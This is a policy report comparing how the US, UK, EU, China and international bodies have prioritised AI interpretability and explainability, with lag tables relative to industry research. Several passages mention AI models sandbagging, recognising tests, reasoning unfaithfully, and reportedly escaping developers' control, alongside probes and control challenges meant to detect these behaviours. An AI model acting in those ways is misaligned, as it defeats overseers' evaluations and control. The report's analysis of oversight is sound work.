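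**Science done by AI.** The last challenge is to judge scientific results from AI systems with more knowledge than human experts. If a model proposes a new alloy, a laboratory may need years to find out whether it lasts. In the meantime, reviewers could collect the model's code, its experimental designs, and assessments from experts and automated judges. They would also have to test the automated judges, for instance by giving them papers with deliberate errors. This work is important but has little to do with interpretability, since reviewers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the model produced it.

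### What changed in the second round

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months. The new list was out by October 2026, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives its headings. The new list has fewer challenges and adds a research area called AI assurance.

| Research area | Challenges, June 2026 | Challenges, second round |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | 5 | 2 |
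| AI control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | none | 2 |

The two interpretability challenges are now "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The challenge on evaluating AI-made science has moved to assurance, where it fits better. The other assurance challenge is about whether people can still justify their trust in a system as conditions change.

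Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from a third to less than a quarter. This doesn't necessarily mean less money, because the council can fund several projects on one challenge and none on another. Automated explanations and agents no longer have their own headings under interpretability, but a team could probably study either under the two headings that remain. But the area now focuses on whether people can detect failures early enough to act, find their causes and correct them, which is a narrower aim than DARPA's June definition of interpretability.

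### How much of this is mechanistic interpretability?

Only the first of the five original challenges is clearly about mechanistic interpretability, since DARPA wanted to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress. Researchers could have worked on the automated explanation and agent challenges with or without studying a model's internals. The challenge on long-term failures ruled out access to internals, and the one on scientific results was about something else. So only one of the 15 challenges was sure to involve mechanistic interpretability, although two of the control challenges also suggested methods that change a model's internal representations.

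Neither of the new headings requires a team to look inside a model. A team could try to predict failures with a probe on the model's activations, or watch for unusual patterns in the commands an agent issues. The programme may therefore fund a lot of mechanistic interpretability or none, depending on which proposals the council prefers.

The council's choice will depend partly on the access researchers get. DARPA promises them the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. In the first round, GovSignals told teams to expect cloud computing and to estimate the "compute or model credits" they needed. Model credits normally pay for a company's commercial service, so a team with only credits could study long-term failures in the best closed models but not the models' internal mechanisms.

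Cloud computing would help mechanistic work more, because a team could rent enough graphics cards to run a large model with published weights, much as NDIF does. A company could also let a university team study a closed model's activations on the company's own computers. AI Forge's published rules do not guarantee this, but eight companies helped choose the challenges, so DARPA is better placed to ask for this access than a university would be.

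### The testing centre at NIST

NIST's testing centre, the third partner in AI Forge and now called CAISSI, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press (2026) reported on 8 November in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, now runs the centre as well.

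The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. That would pay for only six AI Forge projects at the first round's limit. FedScoop reported that the centre's funding was the same in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, while its work became more urgent. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the amount to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, also told Congress that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it needs earn much more in companies.

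DARPA can run AI Forge without a strong partner at NIST, so these problems need not delay the programme. They matter more for how the results are used. CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers, which makes it the most obvious place in the US government to use new interpretability tools. UK AISI has staff who work on model internals for such testing. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks does not mention interpretability, and a centre with so little money is unlikely to add it.

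In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Without these reports, if the centre used a probe to look for deception in a new model, outside researchers would have no way to check whether the probe had detected something else.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

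### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. He described it as "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The accord and related proposals encourage companies to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Both can be useful, but the evaluations can rely entirely on black-box tests, which do not examine a model's internal workings.

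Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States dominant in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments present model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. If he is right, the government may share less of what it learns about the inner workings of models, even though AI Forge expects universities to publish their tools.

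The Associated Press does not mention interpretability in its account of the accord or the Force. This is only weak evidence that neither covers it, because a news report could easily omit it. Trump has also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his council of science advisers, and that report would be a natural place to recommend more interpretability research.

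## Have the European Union, China and international bodies named interpretability too?

The European Union (EU) and China have written explainability into official texts, but their laws only require that people receive reasons for a system's outputs. EU legislators postponed most of the EU's requirements to December 2027 or later. China has come closer to what researchers mean by interpretability, through an aim it stated in 2024 and an older programme of research grants. International bodies have mostly only mentioned the subject.

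### The AI Act's duties to explain

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, sorts job applications or controls the safety of a medical device. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

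Suppose a bank buys a program that gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank's staff can't interpret a score of 612 by itself. The developer could tell them that about one in ten applicants with that score fails to repay, and that scores are unreliable for people with less than a year of payment history. The staff could then interpret the score without knowing how the program computed it. This is roughly what NIST meant by interpretability in 2023, and it is very different from research on the inside of a neural network.

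If the bank relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects the applicant, Article 86 lets her ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right in the EU's data protection law covers fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also applies when a loan officer made the final choice after seeing the score. The weakness is that the bank has to explain a program it didn't build, so its explanation will probably be vague if the developer's instructions are.

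EU legislators delayed many of these rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies Article 13 from 2 December 2027 in areas such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The legislators did not change Article 86, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and they delayed the rules that define those systems. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, noted in a working paper on the proposal that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant whose bank turns her down in late 2026 therefore probably can't use Article 86, though a court could disagree because the working paper is not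 binding.

There are two further gaps:

- Organisations that use high-risk systems to make decisions about people must tell them so, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This duty also waits until December 2027. Without it, the applicant may not know that there is anything to ask about.
- Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that buys its program in November 2027 and barely changes it could avoid the new duties for years.

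Both articles are legal duties, but they count for explainable AI (XAI), because a company can fulfil them without studying the model's internals.

### Access to activations in the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. To help companies do this, independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025.

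The safety and security chapter applies to only a few companies, about 5 to 15 by the drafters' assumption, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is voluntary, but CSET pointed out that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the law, which is a strong incentive to sign. The code itself, though, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

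The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter. The closest phrase is "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency", which is one entry in a long list of possible sources of risk. Companies that sign have to consider it, but they don't have to make their models more explainable.

However, companies that sign the code promise to give their model evaluators adequate access, including "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". The White House's AI Action Plan, published thirteen days later, does not include this support for interpretability. Gradients show how the output would change if each number inside the model changed slightly, and logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word. With activations, an evaluator could use a probe to look for sandbagging, a danger named in the code.

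The access a company must give depends largely on the phrase "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and "including" as introducing a minimum. On this reading, a company could refuse to share activations by arguing that evaluators don't need them. But its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to describe the access it gave, and officials could then ask why it had refused. The code also lets companies weigh the security risks of wider access, which gives them another reason to refuse.

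The same terms cover outside evaluators, whom companies must normally involve. The drafters considered 20 working days enough to evaluate most risks, though that is short for anyone who has to build new white-box tools for an unfamiliar model. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already acceptably safe, or if an early search finds no qualified people.

Companies also promise independent evaluators free access after release to the model, a version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, the reasoning that each writes out before answering. This promise does not cover activations, so a university group that applies after release could test a closed model's behaviour thoroughly but would not be guaranteed access to its internal workings.

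The drafters paid more attention to written reasoning than to activations. They suggested that companies:

- remove training data that might make a model's reasoning unfaithful;
- monitor reasoning that the public can't see;
- tell the AI Office if a new model's reasoning has become harder for people to read.

This is an easier way to learn about a model, because anyone can read the text. It works only as long as the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and UK AISI doubts that it always will. The drafters seem to share this doubt, since they wanted evaluators to use reasoning that is "representative of the model's 'inner workings'".

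The code could also come to require interpretability tools even if its wording stays the same. Companies promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the drafters defined as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. If probes became the best way to detect sandbagging, a company that ignored them would struggle to claim it was following the code. For now, a company could reasonably reply that probes are too unreliable, as UK AISI's mixed results suggest.

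The five levels of recognition grade commitments to research, so they don't suit this promise of access well. The EU has given evaluators a claim to the material that interpretability researchers need, but it has not asked anyone to improve the research. The American plan asks for better research but gives evaluators no such claim.

### One Chinese word for two ideas

Chinese officials and researchers use one word, *kějiěshìxìng*, for both explainability and interpretability. The term in an English translation is therefore mostly the translator's choice, and readers must infer the meaning from context.

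China's cabinet, the State Council, made interpretability a stated aim in its national AI development plan of July 2017, almost six years before the American research plan of May 2023. It wanted advances in machine learning theory to produce AI that was highly interpretable and coped well with new situations. Like DARPA at the time, the State Council wanted new kinds of AI that people could understand, rather than explanations of existing networks.

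By 2022 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, was inviting grant applications under a major research plan on explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods. The plan covers the principles behind deep learning, new methods that combine learning with rules, and uses in science.

The first subject is closest to interpretability. Researchers study, for example, why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones, or why training settles on a good solution. The answers would be general facts about neural networks. They might help with mechanistic interpretability, but a researcher could prove many theorems about training and still not know what a particular model does.

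The plan therefore funds work on explainability and, in part, on something close to interpretability. It is also evidence that governments outside the West paid for such research.

### A stated aim from China's standards body

A more recent text, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), is closer to the language of AI safety. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released it on 9 September 2024 to put into effect the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023. The framework lists "risks of explainability" first among the risks from models and algorithms, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

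TC260 reasoned that the complex internal workings of deep learning systems make their outputs hard to predict and trace. When something goes wrong, engineers can't quickly correct it and nobody can easily say who is responsible. The White House made a similar argument about unpredictability ten months later, but it was more worried about the use of AI in defence than about accountability.

In response, the committee proposed that developers keep improving their systems' explainability, so that they can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and results. It said developers should also make sure these explanations accurately reflect how the system produced the result, much the same condition that NIST's researchers had proposed in 2021. Under the heading "Advance research on AI explainability", TC260 called for research that draws on machine learning theory, training methods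 and human-computer interaction.

The second response is a stated aim. Its references to internal structure and accuracy suggest interpretability, but its reference to studying how people interact with computers suggests XAI. It ranks no higher than a stated aim because TC260 did not name an agency to do the work or allocate money for it.

The framework is also not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. Even so, TC260's stated aims probably carry more weight than those of an ordinary advisory group, since *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as China's most influential AI standards body.

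TC260 adopted version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in the new version about the abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI. It also gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Concern about losing control is a common reason to look inside models, and UK AISI gives a similar reason. But a government can also respond to that concern with more testing or tighter access, so the concern alone doesn't show a greater commitment to interpretability.

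As in Europe, Chinese law requires only explanations to individuals. Since November 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

### What international bodies agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. The signatories, which included China, the United States and India, listed "transparency and explainability" among the issues that need attention, alongside fairness, privacy and several others. They also worried that the abilities of the most advanced models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They proposed more testing and shared scientific study of the risks in general, but did not call for research on how the models work. The declaration therefore mentions explainability without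 making it a research priority.

The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the EU code. About 30 countries nominated advisers. The first full edition, in January 2025, uses "interpretability" in the researchers' sense. The experts concluded that even developers understand little about how their models work, and that interpretability research was still in its early stages despite recent progress.

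The second edition, in February 2026, reported that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. UK AISI had already given this evaluation awareness as a reason to want white-box methods. But the experts do not recommend policies, so governments can accept every finding without promising any research. The report is good evidence of what governments have been told, but it only mentions interpretability and does not commit them to it.

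The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, a list of research priorities for AI safety, includes interpretability. Singapore's government supported the meeting that produced it, which drew more than 100 people, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. The document divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

The participants argued that rivals can share safety research that gives neither side much advantage, as competing aircraft makers do. The argument fits interpretability less well than, say, accident-reporting methods, because a company that understands its models better can probably also improve them faster. The Federation of American Scientists promoted interpretability in 2025 as a way to keep the United States ahead. The Consensus names interpretability more clearly than the Bletchley Declaration does,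 but it also counts as a mention because researchers wrote it and no government has to act on it.

Governments' AI safety institutes have cooperated mainly on testing. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its four areas of work were research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Members have tested models together, for example in several languages. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which makes its emphasis on measuring models clearer.

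### Canada, South Korea and India

Three other governments have reached a stated aim or higher, each in a different way.

Canada comes closest to the British approach. In July 2025, its AI safety institute became a founding partner in the Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI that treats interpretability as a field of its own, though Canada's contribution is not specifically for interpretability.

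South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and lending, must plan how to explain a system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. This legal duty to give explanations applied almost two years before the EU's equivalent. The exception for what is technically possible could weaken the duty most for large neural networks, whose results are the hardest to explain.

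In 2024, India's national AI programme selected a group of responsible AI projects for funding, with explainable AI as one of the themes.

### Is the inside of frontier models a priority elsewhere?

| Body | Text or programme | What it wants | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, 2024 | Explanations for users and affected people | Legal duty |
| EU | Code of practice, 2025 | Explainability considered as a risk factor | Mention |
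| China | Development plan, 2017 | New AI methods that people can understand | Stated aim |
| China | Science foundation plan, by 2022 | Theory of deep learning and explainable methods | Funded programme |
| China | TC260 framework, 2024 | Explainability research, including internal workings | Stated aim |
| 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Attention to explainability | Mention |
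| Independent experts | International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | A review of the evidence | Mention |
| Researchers in Singapore | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Interpretability research | Mention |
| Canada | Alignment Project, 2025 | Alignment research, including interpretability | Funded programme |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Explanations of high-impact systems | Legal duty |
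| India | Responsible AI projects, 2024 | Explainable AI methods | Funded programme |

The most binding commitments are the furthest from what researchers mean by interpretability. Legislators can require a bank to explain a refusal because the bank can usually say something useful, but nobody can yet explain how a frontier model computes its answers. Governments can only fund or otherwise support research into how these models work, and few outside the United States and the United Kingdom have tried.

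By the definition used here, explainability is a named priority in China, and the 2024 framework covers at least part of what researchers mean by interpretability. But none of the Chinese texts assigns anyone to study the internals of the most advanced models, the work that UK AISI's white-box team does. Canada's support goes through a British fund. The EU's main contribution is the promise of access to activations. The value of that access will depend on whether evaluators ask for it and whether the AI Office objects when a company refuses.

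## How long after industry did governments act, compared with explainable AI?

If both counts start with company research, governments acted after industry on both explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability, though DARPA took longer to act on interpretability than on XAI. Governments appear to have been ahead on XAI if the comparison starts with IBM's toolkit, because DARPA asked for proposals three years before IBM released it. They appear to have been behind on interpretability, because NSF funded a national platform for interpretability research more than two years after Anthropic published its first paper on the inner workings of language models. Part of this contrast arises because IBM's toolkit was a product for businesses, while Anthropic's paper was basic research.

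The recognition lag is the date of a government milestone minus the date of an industry milestone, in months:

12 × (government year − industry year) + (government month − industry month)

For DARPA's call of August 2016 and IBM's toolkit of August 2019, the formula gives 12 × (−3) + 0 = −36. The minus sign means the government came first. For the NSF grant of May 2024 and Anthropic's paper of December 2021, it gives 12 × 3 + (5 − 12) = 29. The formula uses only years and months, so a lag can be off by almost a month. Anthropic published its paper on 22 December, and the grant became public on 2 May, when Northeastern University published *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The real gap was therefore just over 28 months.

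### Explainability toolkits, 2019

Three large companies released tools for explaining AI systems in 2019. Microsoft released the first in May, as Open Source For You reported in *Microsoft Open-Sources InterpretML for Solving AI Black Box Problem* (2019). Its toolkit let developers train models that people can read directly, or explain black-box models they already had. IBM followed on 8 August with eight algorithms from its own researchers. In *Introducing AI Explainability 360*, Mojsilovic presented them as a way to serve doctors, loan applicants, regulators and developers, who all need different explanations. Google's service came out on 21 November and calculated how much each piece of input data contributed to a model's output.

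A 2018 contest illustrates what these companies meant by an explanation. FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, asked teams to predict whether people would repay loans secured on their homes, and to explain the predictions. IBM won with a model of two rules with three conditions each, according to Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*. It was right 72 per cent of the time, against about 74 per cent for the most accurate model. FICO's evaluators showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Two short rules are easy to apply by hand, which probably helped IBM win.

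Companies had studied the problem long before they released the toolkits. Microsoft's *Creating AI glass boxes* mentions "years" of earlier work. In August 2015 Rich Caruana of Microsoft and his colleagues published a readable model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, but doctors could see the mistake and remove it. Caruana had already described this type of model in 2012 with researchers at Cornell University.

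### Company work on the inside of networks, 2018 to 2024

In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey (2019) told Google's customers that "inspecting the structure or weights of a model often tells you little" about its behaviour. Less than four months later, on 10 March 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which claimed that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks.

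Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an example from that period. Researchers found a part of an image network that detects cars by responding to wheels below a car body. So they knew both which concept the part detected and how the network built it from simpler ones.

The work began before Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. He had previously worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and in March 2018 he and several colleagues, most of them at Google, published "The Building Blocks of Interpretability". Amodei considers Olah one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme of this kind, though Amodei admits that his account reflects what he saw at the three companies.

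Anthropic applied the method to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied very small models, with no more than two layers, and found a mechanism that continues repeated text. If the name "Okonkwo" appears once and a later sentence begins "Okon", the model finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next. The paper is the earliest on the dated list in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Anthropic and OpenAI must both have been working on the subject before they published, so lags measured from publication are slightly too short.

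None of this was a tool for businesses. For language models, the nearest equivalent of IBM's toolkit is probably Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models. Researchers could use it to study those models without having to train their own autoencoders. The match is rough, because IBM wanted banks and hospitals to use its toolkit.

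### The lag at each level

Each row below gives the first government document found at that level and how many months it came after each of four industry events. A minus sign means the government came first.

| Level | Government milestone for explainable AI | Microsoft's pneumonia model, August 2015 | Microsoft toolkit, May 2019 | IBM toolkit, August 2019 | Google service, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
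| Mention | EU data protection law, preamble, April 2016 | 8 | −37 | −40 | −43 |
| Stated aim | White House research plan, October 2016 | 14 | −31 | −34 | −37 |
| Assigned task | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Funded programme | DARPA's call, August 2016 | 12 | −33 | −36 | −39 |
| Legal duty | EU data protection law, articles, April 2016 | 8 | −37 | −40 | −43 |

In every case, governments acted before industry if the count starts from a toolkit, and after it if the count starts from company research. The choice of toolkit hardly matters. Nor does it matter much whether the EU's duty dates from its adoption or from May 2018, when it began to apply, since even the later date was 15 months before IBM's release. But starting from Caruana's 2015 work turns DARPA's three-year lead into a one-year delay, and starting from his 2012 paper makes the delay four years.

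The interpretability table covers only texts that use the idea at least partly as researchers do. Some levels have several rows because governments took very different steps that belong at the same level.

| Level | Government milestone for interpretability | OpenAI, March 2020 | Anthropic, December 2021 | Google DeepMind's tools, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | UK Taskforce report, September 2023 | 42 | 21 | −10 |
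| Stated aim | US research plan, May 2023 | 38 | 17 | −14 |
| Stated aim | US national security memorandum, October 2024 | 55 | 34 | 3 |
| Assigned task | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 64 | 43 | 12 |
| Funded programme | NSF safety call, early 2023 | 34 to 36 | 13 to 15 | −18 to −16 |
| Funded programme | NSF grant for NDIF, May 2024 | 50 | 29 | −2 |
| Staffed team | UK AISI's White Box Control Team, July 2025 | 64 | 43 | 12 |
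| Funded programme | AI Forge, June 2026 | 75 | 54 | 23 |
| Legal duty | None by late 2026 | – | – | – |

Every lag is 21 months longer when measured from OpenAI's article instead of Anthropic's paper, and another 24 months longer when measured from Google's 2018 article. The lags from company research are positive at every level. The lags from Google DeepMind's tools are mixed because NSF and the White House had already acted by July 2024.

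Under a looser definition of interpretability, government action would also come before some of the research. Congress ordered NIST to define interpretability in January 2021, 10 months after OpenAI's article but 11 months before Anthropic's paper. The table omits this order because NIST's eventual definition concerned what an output means to a user. China's State Council asked for highly interpretable AI even earlier, in July 2017, but it wanted new kinds of AI rather than explanations of existing networks.

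The most direct comparison is between DARPA's offers of funding in each field. Its August 2016 call for explainable AI invited full proposals. Its June 2026 AI Forge notice, which covered interpretability, was only a request for information, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). Universities could apply for money some weeks later, and by August GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first round as closed. DARPA therefore offered money for interpretability 54 to 56 months after Anthropic's paper, compared with 12 months after Microsoft's pneumonia model for explainable AI. Measured from the toolkits instead, the interpretability funding came 23 to 25 months after, while the explainable AI call came 36 months before. DARPA was slower on interpretability in both cases. The difference is smallest, at six to eight months, if explainable AI began in 2012, because DARPA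 then took 48 months to fund it.

NSF's record on interpretability is much better. Its early 2023 call followed Anthropic's paper about as quickly as DARPA's call followed the pneumonia model. But NSF's money arrives gradually. According to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, NSF committed about $1.6 million at the start of the four-year NDIF grant and has since raised that to about $6.2 million of the announced $9 million. Measuring the lag only up to the announcement therefore makes the government look a little faster than it was.

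### If DARPA's explainable AI money counts

The results change completely if part of DARPA's XAI programme counts as interpretability funding. David Bau's group thanked the programme in three papers on the internals of image networks: *GAN Dissection* (2018), *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

There is a good case for counting them, because the group tested causes as interpretability researchers do now. In the 2020 paper they returned to the units for trees and switched off 20 of them. This roughly halved the area covered by trees, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden, so it seemed to be working out more of the scene than it showed. In the 2018 paper they switched off 20 units that caused visible flaws in generated pictures. People preferred the repaired picture to the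 original 72.4 per cent of the time, while switching off 20 random units made no difference.

They also explained a failure in which a classifier called a photograph of a ski resort a bedroom after someone altered the image very slightly. The alteration made the units for snow and mountains less active and those for beds and sofas more active. DARPA's current work on interpretability and robustness has similar aims.

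Counted this way, the government offered the money 43 months before OpenAI's article and 64 months before Anthropic's paper. The gaps are 34 and 55 months if counted from May 2017, when the programme began work, and still 16 and 37 months if counted from November 2018, the strictest date, when the first of the three papers appeared. On any of these dates, the government would have come first in both fields, and the contrast between them would mostly disappear.

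However, DARPA wanted explanations for users, and it is unclear how much of its money went to work on models' internals. All three papers also acknowledge a laboratory that IBM runs with MIT, so the funding was partly industrial. If an acknowledgement in an academic paper is enough to show government support, the date moves back further, because the same papers list an NSF grant for "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", whose number suggests it dates from about 2015.

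It seems more reasonable to treat the XAI programme as early public funding for research on image networks, and the lags of 29, 43 and 54 months as lags for language models. Governments helped fund methods of looking inside neural networks before Anthropic existed, but they were slow to fund the use of such methods on the models that now worry them.

### Why did interpretability take longer?

The law explains much of the difference in the industry dates. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the EU added its own duty in 2016, so companies had customers for explanations before they built toolkits. In VentureBeat's *IBM Research launches explainable AI toolkit*, IBM's Saska Mojsilovic said the toolkit would help businesses that must comply with regulations, and Microsoft mentioned "growing regulator demands". Arya and colleagues also describe a group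 from a major financial regulator that asked IBM for help updating its rules on explanation, because lenders often left more accurate models unused under the existing rules.

Nothing similar has happened in interpretability, and legislators would struggle to change that. Amodei, who wants far more interpretability research, opposes a legal requirement for now because it isn't clear what a law should require of companies. This explains why there is no legal duty, but not why DARPA was slower, since DARPA had military reasons for wanting explainable AI and did not need a law.

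Industry's early role in the field is unlikely to be the main reason governments acted later, though an agency that learns about new subjects mainly from university grant applications might hear late about work that starts in companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published their research openly, and NSF was already asking for ways of "reverse-engineering" trained models in early 2023. Universities had also studied the internals of models from the beginning. *Network Dissection* (2017), from Bau's group, cites earlier studies in which researchers matched single units to objects and trained simple probes on the layers of a network.

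Company leadership could also delay government action by making public money seem unnecessary. In its 2025 consultation on research strategy, the White House wanted to focus on work that companies were unlikely to do. Officials who saw interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have concluded that companies were already handling the subject well. This explanation fits the American and British records quite well, but no official has given it as the reason for waiting.

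Bau's group studied VGG-16, a standard image network that has about 138 million weights and fits easily on one graphics card. The largest Llama model on NDIF has almost 3,000 times as many weights. NSF described access to the internal computations of leading models as "currently unavailable in academia" when it announced the grant.

Cost helps to explain why university research on large models had to wait for public money, but not why governments waited to provide it. Anthropic's 2021 paper used models so small that almost any university could have done the work, and Amodei thinks researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. A funding agency could have started with cheap projects in 2022.

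National security can't explain why one field took longer than the other, because DARPA justified both its explainable AI programme and AI Forge by the needs of the armed forces. In 2016 it was concerned that they would not make full use of AI they didn't trust, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016). DARPA says AI Forge rests on the hypothesis that early research can speed up federal agencies' adoption of AI. A military argument was also not necessary for quick action, since the civilian NSF funded its interpretability platform 25 months before DARPA launched AI Forge.

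The British evidence is the most useful for judging whether staff moving from companies brought interpretability into government. Geoffrey Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind in 2024, and its White Box Control Team appeared the following year, which fits that explanation. But the institute's predecessor had asked for computing power for interpretability in September 2023, before Irving arrived. Joseph Bloom, who leads the Model Transparency team, was known for open-source interpretability tools, not for work at a leading AI company.

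There is less evidence for the United States. The official who conceived AI Forge wrote *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* for LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, which shows that DARPA knew how to reach them. Open Philanthropy, NSF's partner in the 2023 call, had long supported AI safety research. Such contact may have mattered more than hiring.

**Changes of administration.** The changes of president in 2017 and 2025 brought no obvious delay to this research. The XAI programme was announced under President Obama, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* (2016) reported that work would begin in May 2017. Work began that month, four months after President Trump took office. In 2025, within six months, Trump's new administration gave DARPA the task of advancing interpretability,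 which the previous administration had not done in four years.

DARPA also moved at a similar pace in both cases. It planned the XAI programme in 2015 and published the call in August 2016, 8 to 19 months later. AI Forge came 11 months after the Action Plan. Most of the delay over interpretability therefore came before July 2025. Until then, nobody had asked DARPA to act, and it had not started a programme on its own.

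### What two cases cannot show

Comparing two cases can rule out an explanation that predicts the wrong order, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same order. Interpretability differed from explainable AI in who led the research, what it cost and whether the law required it. The dates would look the same whether one of these differences caused the whole delay or each caused part of it.

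The cases are not independent either. DARPA ran both programmes, Bau took part in both fields, and researchers studying image networks developed methods that others later used on language models. Some officials may have thought that the XAI programme had already dealt with the black-box problem, in which case early action on explainable AI would have delayed action on interpretability.

The comparison is also biased because governments eventually took up both subjects. It leaves out research that companies began and governments never supported, which has no lag to measure, and so makes governments look quicker to react than they are.

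A third case gives some idea of what is normal for DARPA. In December 2013 researchers at Google and several universities showed that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. DARPA announced a programme on defences against such attacks 62 months later, in February 2019. It took a similar time, 54 to 56 months, to act on interpretability after Anthropic's paper. Perhaps DARPA usually takes about five years to respond to company research on AI, and explainable AI was an exception because the armed forces wanted it before companies had much to sell.

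## Is interpretability a good choice of government priority?

Interpretability is a good research priority for governments that want better tests of AI systems, but a poor one for those that expect a complete explanation of a large model or a guarantee of how it will behave. The most useful results so far come from simple methods, such as probes, that each answer only one question about a model. Researchers still disagree about how much more is possible. The debate revived in October 2026, when one researcher claimed that neural networks are much easier to interpret than the field had thought.

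### Amodei's case for urgency

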